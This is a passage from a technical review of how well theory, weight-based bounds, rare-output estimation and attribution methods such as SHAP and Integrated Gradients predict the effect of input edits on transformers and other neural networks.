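In practice, programmers add a small constant ε to the variance in layer normalisation so that the network never divides by zero. This caps the amplification, and the 1/n limit returns. Kövér and colleagues show that any such network, on long enough strings, can compute nothing except a constant function. Without ε there is no cap, but they prove that a network with random parameters will almost surely have many strings of sensitivity 0 once the strings are long enough. For a network with vectors of width D and L layers, the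 number of these strings at length N is at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

This is a real bias of the architecture, because a function whose output for each string is set by a coin toss has only about a 63% chance of having even one string of sensitivity 0. In experiments with untrained transformers on 100-bit strings, nearly all the strings also had a sensitivity at or near 0.

PARITY has no strings of sensitivity 0, so the theorem implies that a random network almost surely fails to compute it on long strings. The same holds for FIRST, where every string has sensitivity 1. Kövér and colleagues conclude that transformers cannot learn FIRST for long enough inputs. Yet every transformer they trained on FIRST with 100-bit strings learned it perfectly. The trained networks also learned MAJORITY but failed on PARITY.

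Kövér and colleagues explain the mismatch by noting that their theorem applies only beyond some unknown length, which may be longer than any input used in practice. A rough calculation supports this explanation. For a six-layer network of width 512, which is within the range they tested, the formula gives N^37.6 strings of length N with sensitivity 0. At length 100 this is about 10^75, far more than the 10^30 strings of that length. The theorem therefore can't apply to such a network below a length of about 310, where the two counts are roughly equal, and the true threshold may be much higher.

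The version with ε has the same weakness. With a typical ε of 0.00001, layer normalisation can amplify a difference about 300 times per layer, and the bound uses this factor twice for every layer. For six layers, the number in front of 1/N is around 10^30 before any other constants. The bound is correct but useless for prompts of a few thousand tokens. (Lipschitz constants, which limit a network's response in terms of its actual weights, can be far tighter.)

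Kövér and colleagues prove that the networks which compute FIRST at every length make up a vanishing share of all possible networks. But training does not choose parameters at random, and their argument for trained networks relies on results linking generalisation to the volume of suitable parameters, rather than on a proof about training itself.

These results mainly give a base rate for predicting the effect of an edit. On a long random string, the safest guess is that one flip changes nothing, and a comparison predictor can make that guess without any interpretability result. We can't identify the exceptions from the theorems, and in ordinary text the exceptions matter most. Inserting "not" into a long question can reverse the correct answer, and a trained model may well have an attention head that gives "not" a high weight.

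### Why early and late tokens get more influence

The 1/n argument does not apply to the position from which the network reads its answer. The residual connection carries that position's vector through every layer, so an edit there does not have to pass through an average. Positions also differ because the causal mask lets later positions receive information from earlier ones but not the reverse.

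Both effects appear in a four-token example where each position averages equally over itself and all earlier positions. After one layer, position 1 contains only token 1, position 2 contains equal parts of tokens 1 and 2, and so on. In the second layer, position 4 averages these four vectors. Token 1 appears in all of them, so its share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.52. Token 4 appears only in the last, so its share is (1/4)/4 = 0.06.

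If we add a residual connection and each layer's output is half old vector and half attention average, two layers give token 4 the largest share and token 3 the smallest, which makes the profile U-shaped. The table also shows the result for ten layers.

| Share from attention in each layer | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
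| 50% | 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

If attention contributes half in each layer, ten layers are enough to remove the U shape and leave nearly all the influence with token 1, but the U shape remains if attention contributes only 10%. Whether a deep network favours its last tokens therefore depends on how much attention contributes in each layer.

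Barbero and colleagues (2024) examine this route-counting in *Transformers need glasses!* Information from many tokens has to fit into the single vector at the last position, which they call over-squashing, a term from research on neural networks for graphs. Tokens with few routes to that vector can lose most of their influence. Barbero and colleagues also prove that certain different inputs, such as long runs of the same token that differ by one repetition, can produce almost identical last vectors. The low-precision arithmetic common in language models may then make these vectors exactly identical. For such inputs, the architecture supports the prediction that adding one more repetition will leave the output unchanged.

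Wu and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that, in networks with a causal mask and no residual connections, all influence moves to the first token as the number of layers grows. They noted that real models with dozens of layers show no such collapse, and left the discrepancy as an open problem. Residual connections may explain it, since the table's first row has none and its last row has a strong one.

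### The U shape before training

Liu and colleagues found that language models answered questions about a set of documents better when the relevant document was near the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle. This "lost in the middle" effect prompted the interest in U-shaped profiles. Others have attributed the effect to training or to the way models encode position. Chowdhury (2026) argues in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that the U shape is present before training starts.

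In a newly initialised network, queries and keys are random and their matches are close to zero, so each position gives nearly equal weight to everything it can read. The four-token calculation then describes the network's routing fairly well. For a long prompt and H layers without residual connections, Chowdhury derives the influence of a token at relative position x, where x runs from 0 at the start of the prompt to 1 at the end:

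(ln(1/x))^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer, the formula gives every token an equal influence of 1. With two layers, it gives 2.3 for a token a tenth of the way through the prompt, 0.69 for one halfway through and 0.11 for one nine tenths of the way through. Residual connections add a separate spike in influence at the last token.

Chowdhury compared the full formula, including residual connections, with an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, on inputs of 2,048 tokens. He measured each token's influence as the overall size of the derivatives of the final vector with respect to that token's input vector. The predicted and measured profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99, so they ordered the positions almost identically. The measured profile hardly changed when he removed the model's position encoding, so the encoding does not cause the U shape in this untrained network.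 However, he describes the mixing weight between attention and residual as a fitted parameter, so the match is not entirely a prediction from the architecture.

He then measured the trained version of the same model on 200 texts. The U shape remained, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points had grown from about 100 to about 1,000. Sharp spikes had also appeared, which a theory of equal averaging can't predict. When he joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the spikes lined up with the joins, so the trained model had learned to respond to breaks in the content.

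### Predicted and measured profiles in trained models

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, extended the calculation to trained models. They kept the multiplication of layer matrices from the four-token example but measured how much attention contributes in each layer. Their formula for this share compares the lengths of the old vector, the attention output and the sum of the two:

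share = (length of sum + length of attention output − length of old vector) / (2 × length of sum)

If the old vector has length 10 and the attention output has length 2 and is at right angles to it, the share is about 0.11, close to the last row of the table.

They tested ten models on three collections of text, which gave 30 settings. The largest model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters and 70 layers. To measure each input token's influence, they computed the gradient of the probability of the model's most likely next token with respect to that input token's vector, and took the gradient's length. They averaged these lengths over many prompts of 256 tokens (1,000 per model in the main experiment) and scaled them to add up to one.

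The score for a predicted profile is its Wasserstein distance from the measured one, which is the average distance, as a fraction of the prompt, that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other. With the measured shares, the distance averaged 0.09, or about 23 tokens. It was 0.62 for attention without residual connections and 0.60 with a fixed half share in every layer. Using the measured shares therefore reduced the distance by about 85%, which shows that the strength of the residual connection matters a great deal.

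Both of those alternatives are easy to beat, however, because they put nearly all the influence on the first token. A flat profile, which gives every token the same influence, would be a better comparison. If the attention-only profile puts almost all its influence on the first token, then its distance of 0.62 is also the average relative position of the measured influence. A flat profile has an average position of 0.5, so its distance from the measured profiles would be at least 0.12. The theory's distance of 0.09 is lower than that minimum, but the reduction could be much smaller than 85%.

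The predictions rely more on the architecture for some models than for others. Half of the models use ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. For these models, Herasimchyk and colleagues set the content-dependent part of the score to zero and used only the fixed distance penalties and the measured shares. The predictions for Falcon-RW-7B and MPT-30B were within 0.05 of the measured profile on all three collections. Those for MPT-7B differed from it by 0.11 to 0.19.

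The other five models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so setting the content to zero would also remove the position signal. For these models, the prediction uses average attention and value vectors from the trained network, so it partly describes what the network learned. Chowdhury objects to the whole approach for a related reason, which is that even the residual shares come from trained networks and can't separate the effects of architecture and training.

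The formula used for the shares also matters. On one text collection, a simpler formula based only on relative lengths gave an average distance of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the main formula. But the simpler formula was better for three of the five ALiBi models.

Because gradients only describe tiny changes, Herasimchyk and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger one. They replaced one token's input vector with zeros and recorded the absolute change in the score of the originally predicted next token. The average distance between predicted and measured profiles was again 0.10. The gradient and zeroing measurements differed from each other by 0.06, so much of the remaining error may depend on the choice of measure. Zeroing a vector is closer to a real input edit than taking a gradient is, but a vector of zeros doesn't correspond to any word.

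They also predicted in advance how multiplying all attention outputs by 0.8 or 1.2 would change the influence of the first 26 and last 26 tokens in six models. All 24 predicted directions were correct, though four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predictions weren't independent, because the rule that weaker attention favours recent tokens determines every direction. The predicted sizes were mostly too large. In the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, they expected weaker attention to raise the last 26 tokens' share of the influence by 8.4 percentage points, but it rose by 2.3. The experiment also changed the models' internal attention outputs, so it didn't test whether the theory predicts the effect of editing a prompt.

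### Why the U shape is not guaranteed

Chowdhury calls the effect "a structural inevitability" of deep transformers that generate text. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach a more cautious conclusion. In their analysis, the causal mask can amplify the influence of early tokens, and residual connections can keep the influence of late tokens strong through the layers, but neither has to produce a U shape by itself. They prove that the profile is U-shaped under additional conditions on the parameters, the data, and how the network computes its output from the final vectors.

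A three-token example from Herasimchyk and colleagues shows that the effect can fail to appear even with both ingredients present. Token 2 gives 99% of its attention to itself, and token 3 gives 98% of its attention to token 2. With two layers and a half share from attention, as in the second row of the table, token 2 ends up with 73.5% of the influence, token 3 with 25.5% and token 1 with 1%. Token 2 dominates because token 3 attends to it so heavily. Training can create attention patterns like this one, so the shape of a network's profile can't be determined from its architecture alone.

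### From an average profile to one edit

Based on the average profile, changing one word halfway through a 256-token prompt will probably matter less than a similar change near the beginning or end. But the profile can't be used to predict whether the answer will change, because averaging over many prompts removes the influence of the particular word, which may be filler in one prompt and the name of the person being asked about in another.

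The measurements remove other information too. The length of a gradient has no sign, so a profile can't predict whether an edit makes the model's answer more or less likely. Because the influences are scaled to add up to one, a model that barely responds to any edit could have the same profile as one that responds strongly to all of them. A gradient can also miss the effect of a finite edit, as the bend in the toy function showed.

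Position-bias theory supports one kind of testable claim about input sensitivity. If researchers put the same sentence at the beginning, middle and end of many prompts, changing a word in it should have a smaller average effect when the sentence is in the middle. Liu and colleagues ran similar experiments, moving the relevant document and measuring accuracy. But accuracy depends on more than raw influence, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between their profiles and accuracy failures to future work.

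A forecaster can use the position of an edit and the length of the prompt without looking inside the network. A test of whether activations help predict the effect of edits should therefore give both to the baseline predictor.

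## Bounds and estimates computed from a network's weights

Theorems about the transformer architecture hold for every transformer, so they leave most of any one network's behaviour undetermined. With a particular network's weights, a researcher can calculate more precise results about a whole set of inputs, such as every image within a small distance of a given photograph, without running the network on each one. The result may be a bound, which holds for every input in the set, or an estimate, which can be wrong. Either must be judged against the results of running the network on a random sample from the set.

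### The Lipschitz constant

A function f is K-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

where ‖·‖ is a measure of length, such as ordinary Euclidean length. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which this holds. Unlike a slope at one point, it covers finite edits. An edit of length r can't change the output by more than K·r, however many bends it crosses.

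With x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1, the steepest slope of the toy function max(0, x1 − 1) + x1·x2 is √8, about 2.8, at the corner (2, 1). Raising x1 from 0.5 to 2 therefore changes the output by at most about 4.2. At x2 = 0, the actual change is 1. If the inputs can take any value, the function has no Lipschitz constant, because the slope of x1·x2 in x1 is x2, which is unbounded.

A Lipschitz constant K also tells us how large an edit must be to change a classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier scores "cat" 4 points above the runner-up. An edit of length r changes each score by at most K·r, so it narrows the gap by at most 2K·r, and no edit shorter than 4/(2K) can change the answer. If K is 2, this guarantee covers edits shorter than 1. If the best available bound on K is a loose one, such as 2,000, the guarantee covers only edits shorter than 0.001 and is nearly useless.

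Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple fully connected networks, so no known method is efficient in every case. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) describes the usual shortcut, which is to multiply the constants of the layers. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For common activation functions, it is 1.

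The product can be far too large. Suppose a first layer sends x to (x, x) and a second subtracts one copy from the other. Each layer can stretch a vector by a factor of up to √2, so the product is 2. But the output is always 0, so the true constant is 0. The product is too large because the second layer stretches vectors of the form (x, −x) most, and the first layer never produces them. This error multiplies across layers, so a bound that was loose by a factor of two at each of 24 layers would be about 17 million times too large.

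Engineers can instead build a small Lipschitz constant into the network, for example by scaling down any weight matrix that stretches vectors too much. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) notes that most earlier research concentrated on such constraints. These constraints don't help predict the behavior of a network that is already in use.

### Attention has no constant without limits on its inputs

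Kim and colleagues proved that the standard form of attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, suppose a head's tokens are the single numbers 0, 10 and −10, and the score between two tokens is their product. For the token 0, all scores are 0, so the head returns the plain average, which is 0. If that token moves to 0.01, its scores with the other two become 0.1 and −0.1, the weights shift towards 10, and the output rises to 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the input. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, the slope at the same point is about 6,700, and spreading the other tokens further apart raises it without limit.

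Real transformers avoid this extreme because layer normalisation keeps the vectors that enter attention within a fixed length R. For such inputs, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) prove in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the constant of an attention layer is at most C·√n for a prompt of n tokens, where C depends on the layer's weights and on R. In two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, the steepest slope they measured around real text grew roughly as n^(1/4). At that rate, making a prompt a hundred times longer would raise the slope about threefold, compared with tenfold at the worst-case rate. They also constructed artificial inputs for the same attention layers that did reach the √n rate.

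This growth is consistent with the 1/n limit on a single token's influence, because that limit assumes that attention is spread out and applies to one output position, whereas the Lipschitz constant measures the worst-case change across all positions combined. If every position gives nearly all its attention to the same token, moving that token by 1 moves n output vectors by about 1 each, and the combined length of those changes is about √n. When the scores have a fixed range, attention can't be this concentrated in very long prompts. For such prompts, Castin and colleagues give a bound that doesn't depend on n but grows with R as R²·e^(C·R²), which is already about 73,000 when C = 1 and R = 3.

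These results cover a single attention layer. Multiplying such bounds together to bound a whole transformer would introduce the slack of the (x, x) example at every step.

### Certified robustness

Bound propagation follows a set of inputs through the network instead of multiplying worst cases. In its simplest form, the researcher gives each input an interval, such as a pixel's value plus or minus 0.01, and computes an interval for every neuron in turn. If the interval for the current answer's score lies entirely above the intervals for all other answers, no input in the set can change the answer, and the network is certifiably robust on that set.

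If x1 lies between 0 and 0.9 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, the toy function's first term is always 0 and the product lies between −0.09 and 0.09, so the output also lies in that range. If outputs above 0.5 mean "yes", the answer is certainly "no" for all these inputs.

Intervals don't capture how neurons depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1 and two neurons both equal x, each gets the interval from 0 to 1, so their difference gets the interval from −1 to 1 although it is always 0. More careful methods keep a formula in x for each neuron, which gives the right answer here. They still have to approximate any neuron whose interval includes a bend like the one in max(0, x1 − 1). Treating the two sides of the bend as separate cases makes the result exact, but each such neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. As networks grow, exact certificates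 therefore require much more computation, and the bounds from faster methods become looser.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that most certificates are also local. Each covers only the neighbourhood of one input and can show only that the answer does not change within it. Text needs a different kind of neighbourhood, such as the set of prompts made by replacing words with acceptable substitutes. If each of ten words in a prompt has five substitutes, that set contains about 60 million prompts. Intervals wide enough to cover the vectors for all those words also cover many vectors that correspond to no word, and the certificate has to hold for them too.

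### Proofs that use an explanation

These methods use the weights but no explanation of what the network has learned. Gross and colleagues tested whether such an explanation makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each model had one attention head and no feed-forward network or layer normalisation. There were only 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all of these inputs.

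The learned algorithm is simple. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. The last number in the sequence, which supplies the head's query, hardly affects these weights.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 strategies for proving a lower limit on a model's accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst-case values. A brute-force proof uses no explanation and runs the model on every sequence. Their cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If a model is right on the sequences that contain only the maximum, the last number and one other number, it is also right on sequences that mix those other numbers, so the proof can check combinations of three numbers instead of four. Sub-cubic proofs check only pairs and rely on more of the explanation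 to cover the rest.

A guarantee about a model's accuracy also guarantees how often its output changes correctly when the input is edited. Replacing one number in a random sequence with another random number produces another random sequence. A model that is wrong on at most 4.7% of sequences is therefore right both before and after at least 90.6% of such edits, and in those cases its output changes exactly as the maximum does.

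| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Random edits with both answers guaranteed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | 99.8% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% | 90.6% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% | 40.4% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | about 2 million | 34.9% | none |

The averaging step in the last two rows addresses the same problem that arose with the two copies of x. When two terms share a variable, bounding them separately lets the variable take a different value in each. Moving the average of one term into the other removes most of this inconsistency, and here it doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

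Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually tighter for models that matched the simple description of attention more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations for accuracy and simplicity. The grade is hard to inflate because a bad explanation weakens the guarantee without making it false.

The method gave poor bounds when small unexplained errors combined. Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with a simplified version, the individual errors were small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem would get worse with each added layer. They repeated their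 checks on 604 more models that read sequences of other lengths, but these also had only one layer.

For most purposes, running these models is still more useful than the proofs. Testing them on a few thousand random sequences would show with high confidence that accuracy is above 99%, while the cubic proof guarantees only 95.3%. A comparison predictor who knew only the task and assumed the model did it correctly would be right 99.92% of the time. The proof adds certainty and identifies which untested sequences it covers.

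### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Wu and Hilton's work on rare outputs produces estimates without guarantees. Several of its eight input distributions are built by randomly editing a template. In one, the prompt is "A for _ R for _ C for _", with each gap filled by a random word that has the right initial. For these distributions, the probability that a given token becomes the model's top prediction is the share of a set of input edits that lead to that output.

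The search methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution in which the target token is more common, then correct for the alteration, so an input made a million times more likely counts a millionth as much. One method uses gradients to adjust the word probabilities at each position separately. The other changes one word at a time and takes the rest of the prompt into account. The second did better on the larger models, probably because words interact more in those models.

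Wu and Hilton's best activation method does not require an example of the rare output. It splits each final activation vector into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 model runs into about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the share of them that produce the token is the estimate of its probability. The recombination is valid only if the part and the remainder are independent. Wu and Hilton ensure that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than independence, and Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimates the probability, most of all for the rarest tokens.

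Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It samples artificial activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. Nine rounds that each keep a tenth would give an estimate of one in a billion. Some estimates were far too low where the fitted distribution had the wrong tails.

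Which method wins depends on how one scores mistakes. Wu and Hilton's main loss, for a true probability p and an estimate q, is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high, which favours the recombination method because it tends to overestimate. With a loss that penalises both errors equally, Parulekar and Liu's method beats recombination at all three model sizes. They also introduce a nearly symmetric loss that can score the search methods' estimates of zero without correcting them. On that loss, their method beats both search and recombination, except on the two-layer model, where it ties with recombination. These results make Wu and Hilton's finding that search works best less certain.

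None of these methods offers a guarantee, and they have been shown to outperform random sampling only on small models and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton point out that if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, searching for an input that yields a chosen output would fail, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

### Estimating outputs without running the network

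Those methods still run the model thousands of times. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, have since tried to estimate average outputs from the weights alone. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with random, untrained weights and normally distributed inputs.

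The calculation is exact for the first layer. If a neuron has weights 3 and 4 on two independent standard normal inputs, their weighted sum is normal with standard deviation √(9 + 16) = 5. Setting negative values to zero gives a mean of 5/√(2π), or about 2.0, without running the network on any inputs. Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normal or independent. The method, cumulant propagation, tracks the mean, the covariances and higher-order cumulants, which are zero for a normal distribution and measure departures from it. Tracking more cumulants reduces the error but requires more computation.

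Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of width n and fixed depth, their best algorithm needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and a demanding accuracy target. It bounds the average error over random choices of weights, so the error for a particular network could be larger. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons (about 330,000 weights), the algorithms sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

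The advantage was larger for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events so rare that sampling with a similar amount of computation would have had about a 1% chance of producing even one. It also reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised them for the hardware.

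A method like this could also estimate the average effect of an input edit. One would fix the input at its old value, estimate the average output over all the other inputs, repeat this with the new value, and subtract the first estimate from the second. With 256 inputs, changing one would usually have a small effect, so both estimates would have to be very accurate.

Training is the larger obstacle, because the method starts from a normal distribution and adds the simplest departures from it, but training can make specific, complicated departures important. The Alignment Research Center expects that an algorithm for trained networks will need "advice" about which departures to track, updated at every training step. Its *Competing with sampling* states the underlying conjecture that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate average outputs as accurately as sampling does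 in the same time. The explanation would be about as long as the network's list of parameters or shorter, but people might not be able to read it.

The first version of the conjecture had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. The revised version splits the input into a context and a remainder, and the algorithm must estimate the average output over the remainder for a randomly chosen context. This makes it a conjecture about input sensitivity, because the algorithm must capture how the average output varies with the context.

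An example from the same post shows how structural knowledge could reduce the number of samples needed, and how it could mislead. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate this, compared with 10¹⁸ for direct sampling. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of a trillion.

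The theorems also need an input distribution that someone can write down, but nobody has a formula for the prompts people send to a chatbot. Such distributions often exist only as a large collection of examples. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a way of handling them among the things ARC's programme still needs.

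## What can be proved about inferring sensitivity from attribution scores

Attribution methods are far more widely used than bounds computed from weights, but no standard method's score gives the change in output from a one-unit increase in a feature without strong extra assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published applied papers nonetheless read scores this way, with statements such as "Increasing feature i by 1 unit would change the prediction by" that feature's score. Several theorems show how badly this reading can fail and when it is safe.

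### How SHAP and Integrated Gradients work

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two of the best-known attribution methods. Both compare the input x with a reference input or a distribution of reference inputs.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced to machine learning in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their values from x and the others take values from randomly drawn reference inputs. With d features, the score of feature i is

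φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. In other words, we switch the features one at a time from their reference values to their actual values, record how much the output moves when feature i is switched, and average over all possible orders.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in the same year, moves all the features together along a straight line from the reference input r to x. It averages the slope in feature i along the way and multiplies by the distance that the feature travelled:

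IG_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i ( r + t(x − r) ) dt

The toy function max(0, x1 − 1) + x1·x2 outputs 3 at the point (2, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference input, switching x1 to its actual value before x2 adds 1 and switching it after x2 adds 3, so its SHAP score is the average, 2. Switching x2 first adds 0 and switching it after x1 adds 2, so its score is 1. Integrated Gradients happens to give the same two scores. But resetting x1 to 0 would lower the output by 3, and resetting x2 would lower it by 2. Each score is smaller than the effect of resetting its feature because both methods split the contribution of the product x1·x2 between the two features.

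Both methods are complete, meaning the scores add up to the output at x minus the average output over the reference inputs. Here, 2 + 1 = 3 − 0. Both are linear, so if a model is the sum of two functions, its scores are the sums of their scores. Both also give a score of zero to any feature the function doesn't depend on, a requirement that *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* lists among Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms.

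Suppose a model adds up a separate function g_i of each feature, with no interactions. These properties then determine every score:

score of feature i = g_i(x_i) − average of g_i over the reference inputs

The slope of g_i at x_i does not appear in this formula.

### One score, opposite slopes

The function f(x) = x(2 − x) rises from 0 to a peak at x = 1 and then falls. With 0 as the reference input, completeness makes the score at x equal to f(x) − f(0) = f(x). At x = 1.5, the score is +0.75, but the slope is −1, so raising x a little lowers the output. At x = 2, the score is 0, which makes the feature look irrelevant, but the slope is −2.

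The scores correctly give the effect of moving x from 1.5 back to 0, which lowers the output by 0.75. Using them to predict the effect of a different edit is a mistake.

Knowing the input and output as well as the score is still not enough to infer sensitivity. At x = 1.5, the line x/2 also has an output of 0.75 and a score of +0.75, but it is rising there.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result by treating the inference as a hypothesis test. A researcher wants to know whether a claim about a model holds near x, such as "a small increase in feature i raises the output". She knows the model's class and its attribution scores at x, and uses them, possibly along with a random number, to accept or reject the claim.

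The true-positive rate of her test is the probability that she accepts the claim when it is true, and the true-negative rate is the probability that she rejects it when it is false. Both are worst-case figures, taken for whichever model in the class gives the lowest probability. If she ignores the scores and accepts 30% of the time at random, her rates are 0.3 and 0.7. Any other way of guessing also gives rates that add up to 1. The theorem states that for every complete and linear attribution method, and every test based on its scores,

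true-positive rate + true-negative rate ≤ 1

The theorem assumes that some of the reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of x that the claim is about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to include models that behave the same near x but differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this second condition.

Suppose model A rises near x and model B falls. The proof leaves A unchanged near x but alters it far away, where some of the reference inputs lie. This changes A's average output over the reference inputs but not its output at x, so by completeness its scores must change. For example, let A be the line x/2 between 1 and 2, and bend it below 1 so that its output at the reference input 0 is c. Its score at 1.5 is then 0.75 − c, which we can set to any value, including B's score, without changing the line near 1.5.

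We choose the distant change so that A's score matches B's. By linearity, we can do the same for each feature separately. A test that uses only the scores then accepts the claim with the same probability p for both models. The claim is true of A and false of B, so the test's true-positive rate is at most p and its true-negative rate is at most 1 − p. Computing the scores more accurately would not help, because the two models' exact scores are identical.

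### Recourse and spurious features

One application is recourse, where someone who received an unwelcome decision wants to know what to change. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by x(2 − x), where x is the number of credit accounts in some suitable unit. An applicant at 1.5 sees an attribution score of +0.75 for this feature and opens another account, which lowers her chances because the model's output decreases as x rises above 1.

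Another is checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Consider a function that equals x up to 0.75 and stays flat after that. Its score at x = 1.5 is again +0.75, although small changes to x there don't change the output. A high score can therefore wrongly suggest local reliance, and the score of 0 at x = 2 in the earlier example would hide a real dependence.

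### Are trained networks worst cases?

A test can fail on one contrived model and still work on nearly all the others. The models that training produces may be much less varied than those the theorem covers. For example, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers to fit random functions, and the trained transformers had lower average sensitivity than those functions.

Bilodeau and colleagues give an average-case result for polynomials to show that the problem is not limited to contrived models. The proof assumes that the average output over the reference inputs is zero. It gives a failure probability of at least 0.2858, so scores could still do better than guessing.

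The figure also depends on how one draws the polynomials. One example is random quadratics a·x + b·x², where a and b are independent and normally distributed around zero. With 0 as the reference input, the score at any positive x has the same sign as the slope with a probability of at least 89%. Inferring the slope's sign from the score's sign is therefore usually right for this family, though the same rule would be worthless in the worst case.

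In experiments on eight datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how well attribution scores supported inferences about recourse and spurious features in trained networks. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. The results are presented as ROC curves without the areas under them, so the size of any advantage over guessing is hard to state.

The recourse experiments are weaker evidence than they look, because the test uses only the sign and size of the score. In a linear model, a feature's score is its slope multiplied by its distance from the reference value. If the reference value is the mean of the data and the slope is 2, someone one unit above the mean gets a score of +2 and someone one unit below gets −2. Yet raising the feature increases the output equally for both. A test based on the sign would be right for people above the mean and wrong for people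 below it, so it would perform at chance on a linear model, even though dividing the score by the distance gives the exact slope.

A curve close to chance may therefore result from this way of reading the scores rather than from any complexity in the network. The experiments show that a common reading can fail on trained networks, but not that every reading would. Studies that compare scores with the measured effects of edits address this question more directly.

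### When the class of models is simpler

For a linear model, a feature's score divided by the feature's distance from its reference value predicts the effect of any edit to that feature. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how large a class of models can be before explanations stop helping. They start with all the models in the class that give the observed output at x, then keep only those that would also receive the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less able to fit random labels than the starting set, as measured by Rademacher complexity.

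| What we know about the model | Explanation | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with bounded coefficients | Gradient | Yes |
| Linear apart from tiny, steep wiggles | Gradient | No |
| Differentiable | Gradient | No |
| Slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate | Gradient | Yes |
| Decision tree of limited depth | SHAP | Yes |
| Decision tree of any depth | SHAP | No |
| Sum of one-feature trees of any depth | SHAP | No |

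Unlike the gradient, SHAP uses the model's behaviour over much of the input space, but its scores at x depend only on the overall average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep tree can isolate those inputs in tiny regions and give almost any output elsewhere. The result in the last row is more surprising because SHAP recovers the contribution of each part of such a model exactly. But if a part can jump up and down without limit, we can infer little about its contribution at one value from its contribution at another.

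The gradient is not complete, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to it. It is reliable only for tiny edits, so predicting a larger one also requires a limit on how fast the slope can change. If the slope in one feature changes by at most β per unit, then a step of length h changes the output by

slope × h, give or take β·h²/2

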